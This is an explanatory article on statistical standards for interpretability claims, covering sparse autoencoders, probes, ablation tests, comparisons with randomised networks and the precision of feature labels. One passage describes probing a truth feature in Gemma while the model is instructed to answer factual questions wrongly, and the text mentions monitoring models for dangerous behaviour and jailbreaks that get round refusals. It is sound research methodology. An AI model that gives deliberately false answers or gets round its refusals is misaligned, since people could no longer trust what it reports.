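# Statistical Standards for Claims about Which Internal Features of a Model Are Active

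## What it means to say that a feature is active

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its output by studying the numbers inside it. A neural network turns an input into an output by doing arithmetic in a series of layers. In a language model, the input is text split into short fragments called tokens, and the output is a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the network's internal constants, called weights, until the outputs are good. Because no programmer writes the rules the network follows, researchers have to work out what it computes after it has been trained.

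Interpretability researchers often report that a feature inside a model is active, stands for a concept or causes a behaviour. These claims sound alike but need different kinds of evidence. A large model also has thousands or millions of candidate features, so a careless search will find some that look impressive by chance. Interest in these claims is partly practical. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous behaviour among the field's goals.

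### Units, directions and latents

At each layer, the network computes a list of numbers, often a few thousand long, for each token. Each number is an activation, and each position in the list is a unit, or neuron. Early researchers looked for meaning in single units and found some that respond to one recognisable thing, such as French text. Many others respond to several unrelated things, a property researchers call polysemanticity.

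Researchers therefore turned from units to directions. The list of activations can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per unit, and a direction in that space is a weighted mixture of units. "Feature" now usually means a direction that someone takes to represent something, though Sharkey and colleagues concede that the word has no settled definition. In *Position*, a paper on causal standards for interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) define a feature purely geometrically and leave it to further evidence to establish whether a given feature means anything.

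Directions also allow superposition, the representation of more features than there are units. A space with 3,000 dimensions holds only 3,000 mutually perpendicular directions, so additional features have to overlap with others. Overlap does little harm if few features are present at once. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), by Shi, Li and colleagues, contains about the smallest possible example. Two features, f₁ and f₂, each take the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of each other, and they share a single unit whose activation is h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h indicates the first feature, a negative h the second, and zero neither. This reading fails only when both features are present and cancel out, which has probability p². It recovers a share R² = 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 95% when p is 0.05. The best purely linear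 reading of h recovers at most 50%, however rare the features are, so a failed linear reading is weak evidence that a feature is absent.

Researchers mostly use a sparse autoencoder to separate overlapping features. This is a second, smaller network that turns the activations h into a much longer list z of numbers called latents, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds h as a sum of directions, Σ zᵢdᵢ, plus a constant. It is trained to rebuild h accurately while keeping the number of nonzero latents low. A person or another model labels each latent after reading the texts on which it takes its highest values.

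What "active" means for a latent depends on the autoencoder's design. In the original design, a latent is active when its value is above zero. The JumpReLU version learns a separate threshold for each latent. The TopK version keeps only the k largest values on each input, so a latent can become inactive because other latents' values rose, even if its own did not change. Autoencoders also reconstruct the model's activations imperfectly. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers inserted an autoencoder with 16 million latents into GPT-4, and the model's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

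### Probes, circuits and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier, typically a weighted sum with a cut-off, that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a task, such as identifying which person in a sentence receives an object.

Other tools change the model while it runs. Ablation removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average, so that researchers can see what happens to the output. To ablate a set S of latents, they subtract the latents' share of the activations,

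h̃ = h − Σ zᵢdᵢ (summing over the latents in S),

and let the remaining layers continue from h̃. Patching replaces an activation with the one that the model had on another input. A researcher might run a model on a question about the capital of France, insert an activation from a question about Italy and check whether the answer becomes Rome. Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations, in order to push the output one way.

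### Five claims behind one sentence

Suppose that a latent with the label "French text" takes the value 3.1 on some paragraph, and a researcher writes that the French feature is active. The sentence can carry any of these claims:

1. The latent's activation exceeded a stated threshold on this paragraph.
2. The paragraph contained French.
3. One can decode from the model's activations whether a text is French.
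4. The model uses that information, so that its output depends on it.
5. The feature causes a particular behaviour, say replying in French, by the route that the researcher describes.

Once the threshold and the autoencoder are fixed, the latent's recorded activation shows whether it exceeded the threshold. Somebody has to check whether the paragraph contained French without relying on the latent. Decodability concerns a population of texts, and it can hold even if this latent is useless, because a probe may draw on other directions. These claims are only loosely ordered, since ablating a latent may change the output even if its label is wrong.

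Most overclaiming seems to come from assuming that a model uses whatever information can be decoded from it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using an existing truth probe and instructing the model to answer factual questions wrongly. They ranked an autoencoder's 16,384 latents by how closely each latent's direction aligned with the probe's weights, and again by how strongly a small change in the latent affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 latents in each ranking had 12 in common. Fewer than one would be expected by chance, but most of the latents that best matched the probe were still not among those that most affected the model's preference.

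They then ablated latents and counted how often the answer flipped. Removing 16 latents that were near the top of both rankings flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing latents that were near the top of only the probe's ranking flipped 6%, and removing randomly chosen latents flipped 1%.

The contrast is weaker than it looks from these figures, because the sensitivity ranking already measures how the True/False answer responds, which favored the shared latents in a test of that same answer. When the team ranked latents on one half of the statements and ablated them on the other, the shares were 12% for the shared latents, 8.5% for the probe's own and 1% for random ones. The probe's latents therefore do affect the answer, but less than one would expect from their prominence in the probe. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) makes the more general point that the most selective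 features often don't have the largest causal effect.

A neuron's effect on predictions can also depend on the size of the model. Shi and colleagues recount a 2023 experiment by Gurnee and colleagues on single neurons that detect French text. Ablating one such neuron raised prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion. A neuron can therefore be an excellent detector in both models but substantially affect predictions in only one.

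Evidence that a model uses a feature does not establish the route by which the feature affects its output. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with refusal, a model's habit of declining harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict refusal, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may claim that effect for the conditions tested. The result does not establish that the researcher has found the refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold under new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals). A counterfactual claim about what would have happened on one particular prompt under a different activation needs still stronger evidence.

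### Two schemes for grading claims

Shi and colleagues sort claims about a feature into six levels:

- L1, representation: some method of decoding the feature from the activations beats a predictor that ignores them.
- L2, accessibility: a decoder of a stated type recovers the feature's value to a stated accuracy, R² ≥ 1 − ε.
- L3, identification: researchers have recovered the feature's actual direction, apart from its sign, its scale and the order in which features are listed.
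- L4, functional substitution: the model behaves as before when a reconstruction replaces its activations.
- L5, causal deployment: intervening on the feature moves behaviour "through the claimed pathway".
- L6, mechanistic faithfulness: the account predicts the results of interventions to which nobody had fitted it.

A higher level does not necessarily include the lower ones. Researchers can often read a feature's values accurately even when several sets of directions would explain the activations equally well. This is a failure of identifiability, meaning that the available observations are not enough to single out one explanation.

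*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws on the history of neuroscience to propose principles for research. P0 is that every inference depends on how one measures. Activation patching, for instance, can give different results when the input is corrupted in a different way. P1 is to treat the object of study, whether a neuron, a feature or a circuit, as a hypothesis that may be wrong. P2 separates information that is merely represented from information that the computation uses, and P3 separates causal relevance (changing the component changes the behaviour) from causal role (what the component does). P4 concerns how several roles fit together. P5 is to look for what stays the same across conditions, such as separately trained copies of a network, and then to revisit the choice of object.

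The case for distinguishing relevance from role comes partly from research on zebra finches. Briefly silencing a brain region in these birds disrupts their song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate disruption occurred because the sudden silencing disturbed downstream circuits. In language models, ablation can mislead in the opposite direction, because later components partly compensate when researchers ablate an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens). An ablation can therefore make a component look more or less important than it is.

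The five claims line up with the two schemes only roughly.

| Claim | Nearest level | Nearest principle |
|---|---|---|
| The activation exceeded a threshold | None | P0, on measurement |
| The concept in the label was present | L1, loosely | None |
| The information is decodable | L1 and L2 | P2, the "represented" side |
| The model uses it | L5, in part | P2, the "used" side |
| It causes the behaviour by the claimed route | L5 in full, and L6 | P3 and P4 |

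Neither scheme properly covers how often a label is accurate when its latent fires. L1 comes closest, but a latent can carry some information about French and still fire on many texts that are not in French.

The larger disagreement is over what researchers may assume. Shi and colleagues assume that features are directions and ask how much a result establishes about them. Hu and colleagues treat the choice of directions as uncertain too, and they want researchers to revisit the questions repeatedly instead of answering each one once. L1 and L2 include numerical criteria, but the principles do not. Identification (L3) and substitution (L4) have no direct counterpart among the principles. No level corresponds directly to the comparison across separately trained networks in P5.

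The principles and the levels also divide causal evidence at different points. A plain ablation result bears on P2 but does not settle P3. It falls short of L5 as worded, because it reveals no pathway. Shi and colleagues do not apply that wording entirely strictly. They credit an experiment that patched two-dimensional representations of days and months with L5 evidence "for the tested intervention", because the answers changed. The six levels seem more convenient for grading a single published result, but the principles guard better against carefully studying the wrong kind of object, an error that no level would catch.

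### Sixteen prompts out of twenty

In an invented example, a researcher picks one feature and 20 prompts, and records the model's score on each prompt (say, the probability it gives to the correct answer) with the feature intact and with it ablated. Ablation lowers the score on 16 prompts and raises it on 4. Joshi and colleagues would first ask for the estimand, the exact quantity the experiment is meant to estimate. Here it is the share of prompts of this kind on which ablating the feature lowers the score.

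The null hypothesis is the assumption under test, usually that there is no effect. Here it is that ablation is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, argue that the definition must also include the condition that every other assumption behind the calculation holds.

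The sign test computes the p-value by treating each prompt as the toss of a fair coin. Twenty tosses can come out in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely ways. Of these, 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1 = 6,196 have 16, 17, 18, 19 or 20 falls, which gives a probability of 0.0059. The researcher would have found 16 rises just as remarkable, so the two-sided test doubles this probability, giving a p-value of about 0.012.

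By convention, many researchers call a result significant when p is at most 0.05. A false positive is a significant result when the null hypothesis is true, and a false negative is a nonsignificant result when there is a real effect. Power is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size. With 20 prompts, a sign test is significant only if the score changes in the same direction on at least 15 of them (p = 0.041), because 14 gives p = 0.115. If ablation lowers the score on 70% of all such prompts, the experiment has only 42% power; if it lowers the score on 80%, power is about 80%. A null result from 20 prompts is therefore weak evidence against a moderate effect.

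False positives accumulate over many tests. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the whole set. For 20 independent tests at the 0.05 level, with no real effects, it is 64%. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. Holding it at 10% tolerates some errors in a long list, whereas controlling the family-wise error rate aims to avoid any.

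If the assumptions hold, 16 out of 20 is fairly good evidence that ablating this feature lowers the score more often than it raises it. The 95% confidence interval for the true share of such prompts on which ablation lowers the score is about 56% to 94%. The p-value of 1.2% is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, because it is calculated by assuming that hypothesis. This misreading is common. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with over 15,000 participants and found misunderstandings of this sort among students, clinicians and researchers. A Bayes factor measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another, which is closer to what such readers want to know.

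The sign test also ignores the size of each change. Sixteen falls of 0.01 and four rises of 0.3 would produce the same p-value, even though the average score would have gone up. And it assumes the prompts are independent. If the 20 prompts were five paraphrases of each of four questions, the researcher might have only four independent observations, and even if all four changed in the same direction, the p-value would be 0.125.

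The result also doesn't show that this feature matters more than others. The null hypothesis was that ablation has no systematic effect, but removing almost anything from a working network may do some damage. To show that this feature matters more, the researcher has to ablate random features of similar strength on the same prompts. Tiwari and colleagues did ablate random latents, but matched them only in number to the other latents they ablated, and removing the random ones hardly changed the model's output probabilities. Even with a well-matched control, the experiment would be evidence only about whether the model uses the feature, not about whether the label is right or how ablation lowers the score.

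The p-value's validity also depends on how the researcher chose the feature and the prompts. Adding prompts until the result looks good makes the p-value invalid, a problem that e-values, another measure of evidence, can avoid. Searching through many features and reporting the best also makes it invalid, unless the researcher corrects for the number of tests. If someone ran this experiment on all 16,384 latents of an autoencoder like the one in the Gemma study, and none had any systematic effect on the score, about 194 would still show a split at least as lopsided as 16 to 4. The figure of 0.012 holds for a feature the researcher chose before looking at the scores.

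## Signals of sentiment found in an untrained network

One way to test how readily a method produces false findings is to apply it where there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper by Méloux and colleagues that later appeared at the machine learning conference ICML, includes a small demonstration. The team used the architecture of BERT, a Google language model, with random weights, so the network had learned nothing. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and averaged each layer's activations over the tokens in each sentence.

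For each layer of the untrained network, the researchers computed the principal components, the directions along which the averaged activations vary most, and correlated each component with the sentiment label. Some of these correlations had p-values below 0.05. The researchers also trained a simple probe on each layer, and it predicted the sentiment of sentences outside its training set better than chance.

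A researcher who did not know about the random weights could have published these results as evidence of sentiment features. But with 300 sentences, a correlation is significant once its size exceeds about 0.11, which corresponds to little more than 1% of the variance. Someone who tests, say, 50 components in each of 12 layers should also expect about 30 significant correlations even if no component has anything to do with sentiment. Méloux and colleagues deliberately did not correct for the number of tests, and they do not expect the individual correlations to remain significant after such a correction.

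### The dead salmon

The demonstration imitates a brain scan of a dead fish. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of tissue, called voxels, and researchers usually test each voxel separately for a response to a task. For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest, and counted a voxel as active if its p-value was below 0.001 and it belonged to a cluster of at least three.

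Sixteen of the 8,064 voxels passed, including a cluster inside the brain cavity. About eight would pass by chance alone. Sixteen is still not very surprising, because the team had smoothed the images, as is usual. Smoothing makes neighbouring voxels rise and fall together, so false positives come in clumps. When the team controlled either the false discovery rate or the family-wise error rate, no active voxels remained, even at a lenient limit of 25%.

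Many neuroscientists were skipping this correction at the time. In a later journal article with the same title, Bennett and colleagues looked at 260 fMRI studies that *NeuroImage* published in 2008 and found that about a quarter did not correct for multiple comparisons. At one conference poster session, 33 of 42 presenters did not make the correction.

Nothing in the salmon's brain depended on the photographs, so correcting for the number of tests was enough to remove the finding. The untrained BERT, however, does process the film reviews. It gives each word its own arbitrary list of numbers, and the average over a sentence is a scrambled record of its words. A probe can learn which parts of that record go with "superb" and which with "dreadful". Its accuracy therefore reflects a real association between activations and sentiment, which correcting for multiple testing will not remove. It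 would still be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned to represent sentiment. Méloux and colleagues accordingly treat the uncorrected correlations as the easy case. The harder cases are results that are large compared with chance but ordinary compared with a randomised network.

### A p-value from randomised networks

For the harder cases they propose a test with these steps:

1. Choose a statistic T that measures how well an explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy on new sentences.
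2. Apply the method to the trained network and record the result, T_obs.
3. Build B null networks, which have the trained network's architecture but lack the mechanism under study.
4. Run the whole method afresh on each null network, including any training it involves, and record T each time.
5. Compute p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as T_obs) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 99 null networks do at least as well as the trained one, p = 4/100 = 0.04. The extra 1 in the numerator and denominator counts the trained network's own result. Under the null hypothesis, the trained network is one more draw from the same family as the B null networks, so its result is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all B + 1 results. The chance that it ranks in the top k is therefore k/(B + 1), which is the p-value the formula gives a result ranked kth. Without the extra 1, a result that beat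 every null network would get a p-value of zero, which no finite number of comparisons can justify.

With B null networks, the p-value cannot be smaller than 1/(B + 1). The minimum is 0.05 with 19 null networks and 0.0099 with 100. This limit becomes a problem when there are many tests. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest way to control the family-wise error rate, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 1,000 features and an overall rate of 0.05, each feature needs a p-value of 0.00005 or less, which requires at least 19,999 null networks.

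A researcher needs far fewer null networks if she treats the search as part of the method. In each null network she searches all 1,000 candidates and keeps only the best score. She then compares the best score in the trained network with the B best scores from the null networks. This is a single test of the whole search, so 19 null networks are again enough to reach p = 0.05. The test also works for sparse autoencoders, because every autoencoder has a best-scoring latent, even though latent 17 of an autoencoder trained on one network has no counterpart in an autoencoder trained on another.

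The same formula applies to the invented ablation experiment, in which switching a feature off lowered the model's score on 16 of 20 prompts. Suppose the researcher also ablates 99 random features of similar strength in the same model, and 11 of them lower the score on at least 16 prompts. Then p = 12/100 = 0.12, ten times the 0.012 from the sign test, which did not compare the feature with others.

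Méloux and colleagues write that no dead-salmon artifacts can remain if all the null network's weights are random. That is slightly too strong, because a random network will still pass a test at the 0.05 level up to one time in twenty.

### What each kind of null network tests

The many ways to build a null each remove something different. In the table, an embedding is the list of numbers a network first uses to represent a token, a block is one of the network's repeated processing stages, and a checkpoint is a copy of the network saved partway through training.

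| Null | What it preserves | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | The architecture and the input | Does the result depend on training at all? |
| Random blocks, trained embeddings | Also the learned embeddings | Do the blocks add anything to the embeddings? |
| One block reinitialised | Everything learned elsewhere | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
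| Rotated representations | Distances and angles between activations | Does the result depend on these particular units or directions? |
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its activations | Are the activations associated with the labels at all? |
| Early checkpoint | What the network learned first | Did the result emerge only later in training? |

A result can pass one of these tests and fail another. Given enough sentences, the probe on the untrained BERT would probably pass a test with shuffled labels, because the words in a review predict its sentiment. But there is no particular reason to expect it to outperform probes on other random networks.

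Some combinations of method and null are pointless. Applying a rotation Q to both the activations and a linear probe's weights leaves the probe's predictions unchanged, because (Qw)·(Qx) = w·x. A probe trained on rotated activations should therefore do about as well as the original, whatever the network has learned. But rotation is a demanding test of the claim that a particular neuron detects French, because it spreads that neuron's activity over many units.

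Méloux and colleagues point out that rotating a layer, reinitialising a block or shuffling labels takes at most a single pass through the network, without retraining it. Applying the interpretability method to each null can take more compute than creating the null. A linear probe takes little time to train, but testing a sparse autoencoder against 19 null networks would require training 19 additional autoencoders.

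### How probe results shrink

Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three probing tasks, comparing the trained network with 100 randomised networks in each. The first task was sentiment again, now with a trained BERT and 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised networks at the 0.05 level. At each layer, probes on at least 5 of the 100 randomised networks did as well as or better than the probe on the trained network.

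BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over random networks grew in the later layers, and the experiment may have had little statistical power. This version of BERT has 768 units per layer and each probe was trained on 900 sentences, so a probe had nearly as many weights as training examples. Without regularization, such probes overfit, and the resulting noise can hide a real difference between networks.

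The second task was to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the activations for single tokens in 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in BERT's middle layers, as earlier researchers had found. All layers did well against a baseline that always guesses the most common category. Only the middle layers stood out against random networks, and by a much smaller margin. Token embeddings already contain much of the information about parts of speech, since a word like "the" is nearly always an article, and random layers preserve that information.

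For the third task, the team used Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. They kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the blocks. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, perhaps partly because place names often reveal the language of a region. Random blocks reduced R² to about 0.38 by the last layer, and the trained blocks did slightly better. In the final layers, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the average null network.

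The standard deviation in that last figure measures only how much the random networks differ from one another. If they are nearly alike, even a small gain in R² will be many standard deviations. A gap that large is good evidence that the trained blocks contribute something about geography, but on its own it doesn't indicate how much.

One hundred null networks are also too few for an analysis of many layers. A Bonferroni correction over BERT's 12 layers would require a p-value of about 0.0042 or lower, but 100 null networks cannot produce one below about 0.0099. The team would have needed at least 239 null networks for any layer to pass.

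### Random concepts in image classifiers

Researchers on image classifiers had met a version of this problem years earlier. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) to measure, for instance, how much a network's recognition of zebras depends on stripes. The user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two by their activations at some layer. The concept activation vector v is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. For each zebra picture x, one computes

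S(x) = ∇h(x) · v,

where h is the network's score for "zebra" as a function of the activations, and ∇h(x) is the gradient of that score at the picture's activations. S(x) is positive if a small step toward "striped" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which this is so.

Any set of pictures yields a vector, even a set chosen at random. Kim and colleagues therefore retrained the vector, typically 500 times, with a different batch of random pictures each time. They used a t-test, which compares an average with the variation around it, to check whether the mean TCAV score differed from 0.5, and applied a Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses. This early attempt to check an interpretability result against randomness varied only the comparison pictures, not the network.

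The t-test is a weak safeguard because, with enough runs, even a small difference from 0.5 becomes significant, whether or not the concept is meaningful. If the scores have a mean of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.2 across runs, the difference is not significant with 30 runs (p is about 0.4), but with 500 runs p falls below 0.001. The runs also share the same concept pictures. An arbitrary batch of photographs will have some peculiarity, such as a lot of sky, which may affect the scores consistently across all 500 runs.

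Later versions have a better comparison. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) compares a concept's scores with those of vectors trained to separate one random set from another, and uses the average of those random scores as the null value instead of 0.5. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) gives evidence that TCAV's t-test underestimates how much null results vary. It shuffles the labels of the concept pictures 500 times to see what scores would arise by chance, and reports no false positives among the concepts examined. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) offers rules for how many random pictures to use.

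### Readable latents in random transformers

The most prominent failure in a comparison with random networks involves sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used the trained version of each model and three randomised versions. For the first, they redrew all the weights, including the embeddings, at random with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. For the second, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings. The third was the model before its first training step. As a control, they also ran the trained model with fresh noise in place of every token's embedding, so that the same word had a different embedding each time it occurred.

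Each autoencoder had 64 times as many latents as the layer had units and kept the 32 largest latent values on each token. The team sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a label for each sampled latent. It then read texts with some tokens marked and judged, from the label alone, whether the latent had fired on those tokens. The score was the AUROC, the probability that a judge ranks a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives a score of 0.5.

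In the largest model, the curves for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control performed close to chance. The randomised networks did worse in the smallest models, so the problem seems to grow with size. Results were similar when the team trained some autoencoders on a billion tokens instead of 100 million, and when they varied the number of latents. However, the team repeated the measurements with five random seeds only for the smallest model, and 100 latents is a tiny sample of the roughly 262,000 in an autoencoder for the largest model. Overlapping curves from such samples cannot rule out a modest difference between the trained and randomised networks.

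The examples suggest how a random network can get a good score. In a network with fully random weights, one latent fired on "Stark" in the place name Starkville, the company name Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The labelling model described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Another latent fired on "tasks", and its label described responsibilities and jobs in a professional context. The latents respond to single tokens, but the labels make them sound like concepts. A judge can still do well with such a label if the label helps it pick out the token.

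Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is low when a latent's activity is concentrated on one or a few tokens and high when it is spread over many. Entropy was generally lower in the randomised networks than in the trained one, where it also rose from layer to layer. Only the trained network had latents that responded to a wide variety of tokens and still matched their labels well. Training therefore changes the latents in ways that the average score obscures.

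Random layers preserve some structure for a simple mathematical reason. Suppose the input is a sparse combination of directions, x = Dz plus noise, where most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z plus transformed noise, which is a sparse combination of new directions with the same z. An autoencoder can often recover this combination whether W is trained or random. Real layers are not purely linear, but in the team's toy experiments, small random networks kept this sparse structure and sometimes sharpened it. The control fits this account, since the scores collapse when it destroys the link between a word and its embedding.

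Other evaluations do separate trained from untrained networks. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) built *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for sparse autoencoders, and later used it to compare the trained Pythia-1B with a randomly initialised copy. Autoencoders on the trained model generally scored well above those on the random one. The exception was targeted probe perturbation, which ablates the latents most relevant to one class of text and checks that only the probe for that class loses accuracy. Probes on the random model start from a much lower accuracy, so the two scores are hard to compare. Karvonen and colleagues warn that they designed most of the tests to compare autoencoders on the same model. SAEBench also includes an automatic labelling score, so the two sets of results are in some tension. Still, tests that depend on what the autoencoder is useful for seem more promising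 than the readability of labels for detecting learned features.

### Four ways to be wrong

Méloux and colleagues sort the errors behind such results into four failure modes:

- F1, estimation error: the result depends on the sample, the random seed or a missing correction for multiple tests. The salmon is an example, and so are TCAV scores that change with the random pictures.
- F2, misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. The linear reading of two features that share one unit is an example, and more data would not improve it.
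- F3, non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- F4, mismatch between estimand and claim: the researcher measured one thing and claimed another, for instance when she can decode sentiment and reports that the network computes it.

Méloux and colleagues attribute the BERT demonstration to F1 and F4 together. More data and proper corrections reduce F1, and null networks expose much of F4. Neither approach helps with F2, which requires a wider class of explanations, or with F3. They consider F3 the deepest problem because two explanations may both outperform every null network and still contradict each other.

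### Whether a random network is the right comparison

A random network still carries information about its input, so one might object that failing to beat it proves very little. Heap and colleagues concede something close to this when they say that an autoencoder on a random network may be accurately capturing the simple computation the network performs.

The objection is right for some claims. If a researcher claims only that one can decode parts of speech from BERT's first layer, the claim is true whether or not a random layer would do as well. The relevant checks are accuracy on new sentences and a comparison with shuffled labels. Someone who wants a working detector has no reason to care whether training produced the signal. Méloux and colleagues reply that the random network separates what the model computes from what was already in the input, so researchers should measure how much the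 trained model improves on the random network. This is a good answer if the claim is about learning or computation, but it doesn't make the simpler claim false.

The test can also be too strict for claims that a model uses a property. A trained model might rely heavily on the sentiment of individual words, which its embeddings already encode. Its later layers may then make sentiment no easier to decode than random layers would, even though removing that information could change the model's answers. If a probe performs no better on the trained model than on the null networks, that is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the property.

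For other claims, comparison with a random network is too lax a test. Training changes almost everything about a network, including the size of its activations and how much it retains about each word, so any property related to meaning may become easier to decode as a by-product. The geography probe surpassed the random networks by 25 standard deviations, but this does not establish that Pythia has a map or uses one to answer questions. The choice of random weights also matters. Heap and colleagues found that weights redrawn with the trained model's mean and variance gave results closer to the trained model's than the original starting weights did, which makes the starting weights an easier baseline to beat.

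Random networks are least useful for testing claims about what causes a behaviour. An untrained language model predicts text so badly that damaging it further means little, so Heap and colleagues disregard their measure of prediction loss for every randomised model. These claims need a comparison from inside the trained network, such as the 99 random features in the ablation example or random circuits of the same size as the proposed one.

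## How often a feature's label is right when the feature fires

A comparison with random networks can show that training shaped a set of features, but not whether any one feature's label is accurate. A feature labelled "French text" may fire on text that isn't French or fail to fire on text that is. Researchers have checked for these false positives far more often than for false negatives.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

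Probably the best-known labelled feature is one that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found it in Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They trained three sparse autoencoders on the model's middle layer, the largest with about 34 million latents. They picked four features with straightforward meanings to examine closely, this one and three others that responded to brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions.

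The team wanted to know whether the concept is reliably present when the feature is active, which they called specificity. For each feature, they took about 1,000 activations from the autoencoder's training data. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated how well each text matched the label, and the team checked some of the ratings by hand. They then compared the ratings with the strength of the activations.

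The texts that activated a feature strongly all matched its label closely, but the match got worse as activations weakened. The bridge feature fired weakly on other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks. The transit feature fired weakly on mechanics' instructions about which through-holes to use.

Templeton and colleagues suggest several explanations. The strength of an activation may represent the model's confidence, or how central an example is. The autoencoder may have separated the features imperfectly, overlapping directions may interfere with one another, or the label may be slightly wrong. The ratings can't be used to determine which explanation is right. The team was not very worried, because the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most, and because rounding small activations down to zero can improve specificity with little loss of reconstruction accuracy. This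 is a fair defence of the labels for anyone who applies a higher threshold, but the team itself counted any nonzero activation as active, including weak ones.

They made less progress on whether the feature fires whenever a text is about the bridge. As a basic check, they used the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature had the highest average activation of all features on each one. These sentences are among the clearest examples of text about the bridge, so the check is little evidence of whether the feature fires on passing mentions.

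### Where the threshold comes from

For each latent, an autoencoder computes a score, s = w·h + b, where h is the list of the model's activations and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The original design, ReLU, which Anthropic used, has a cut-off of zero. Zero is a somewhat arbitrary cut-off, because a different b would change which activations score above it. JumpReLU learns its cut-offs, and TopK's cut-offs depend on the scores of the other latents. BatchTopK, a common variant, keeps the highest scores across a whole batch of inputs during training, then uses an estimated fixed cut-off afterwards.

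Suppose that a "French text" latent gets a score of 0.8 on some token. Whether it is active depends on the rule:

| Design | Cut-off on this token | Is the latent active? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | Yes |
| JumpReLU | 1.1, learned for this latent | No |
| TopK, k = 64 | 0.7, the 64th-highest score | Yes |
| TopK, k = 32 | 0.9, the 32nd-highest score | No |

The model's state is the same in every row. The disagreement can be larger in practice, because separately trained autoencoders would also give different scores. A report that a feature was active on an input is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the autoencoder and its rule.

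### The label as a classifier

Once the threshold is fixed, we can treat the latent as a detector for the concept in its label and count its errors. Suppose that in a million tokens, the latent fires on 1,000, the concept occurs on 2,000, and both happen on 800.

| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent fires | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Latent silent | 1,200 | 997,800 | 999,000 |

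Precision is the share of firings on which the concept is present, here 800/1,000 = 80%. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the latent fires, here 800/2,000 = 40%. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of tokens where the latent fires and the concept is present by the number where at least one of these is true, which gives 800/(1,000 + 2,000 − 800) = 0.36. Plain accuracy is useless here because it barely distinguishes this latent, which is right on 99.86% of tokens, from one that never fires, which would be right on 99.8%.

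Templeton and colleagues' "specificity" is closest to precision. In medicine, specificity is the share of negative cases that a test correctly classifies as negative. In this example that share is 99.98%, which sounds much more impressive than the precision.

Precision and recall depend on the activation threshold. If 297 of the 300 strongest firings are correct, a threshold that keeps only those 300 raises precision to 99% and lowers recall to 15%. Precision falls when the concept is rarer, which matters a good deal in safety monitoring. With synthetic data, researchers don't have to judge whether the concept is present. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses such data to compute the precision and recall of latents against 16,384 known features.

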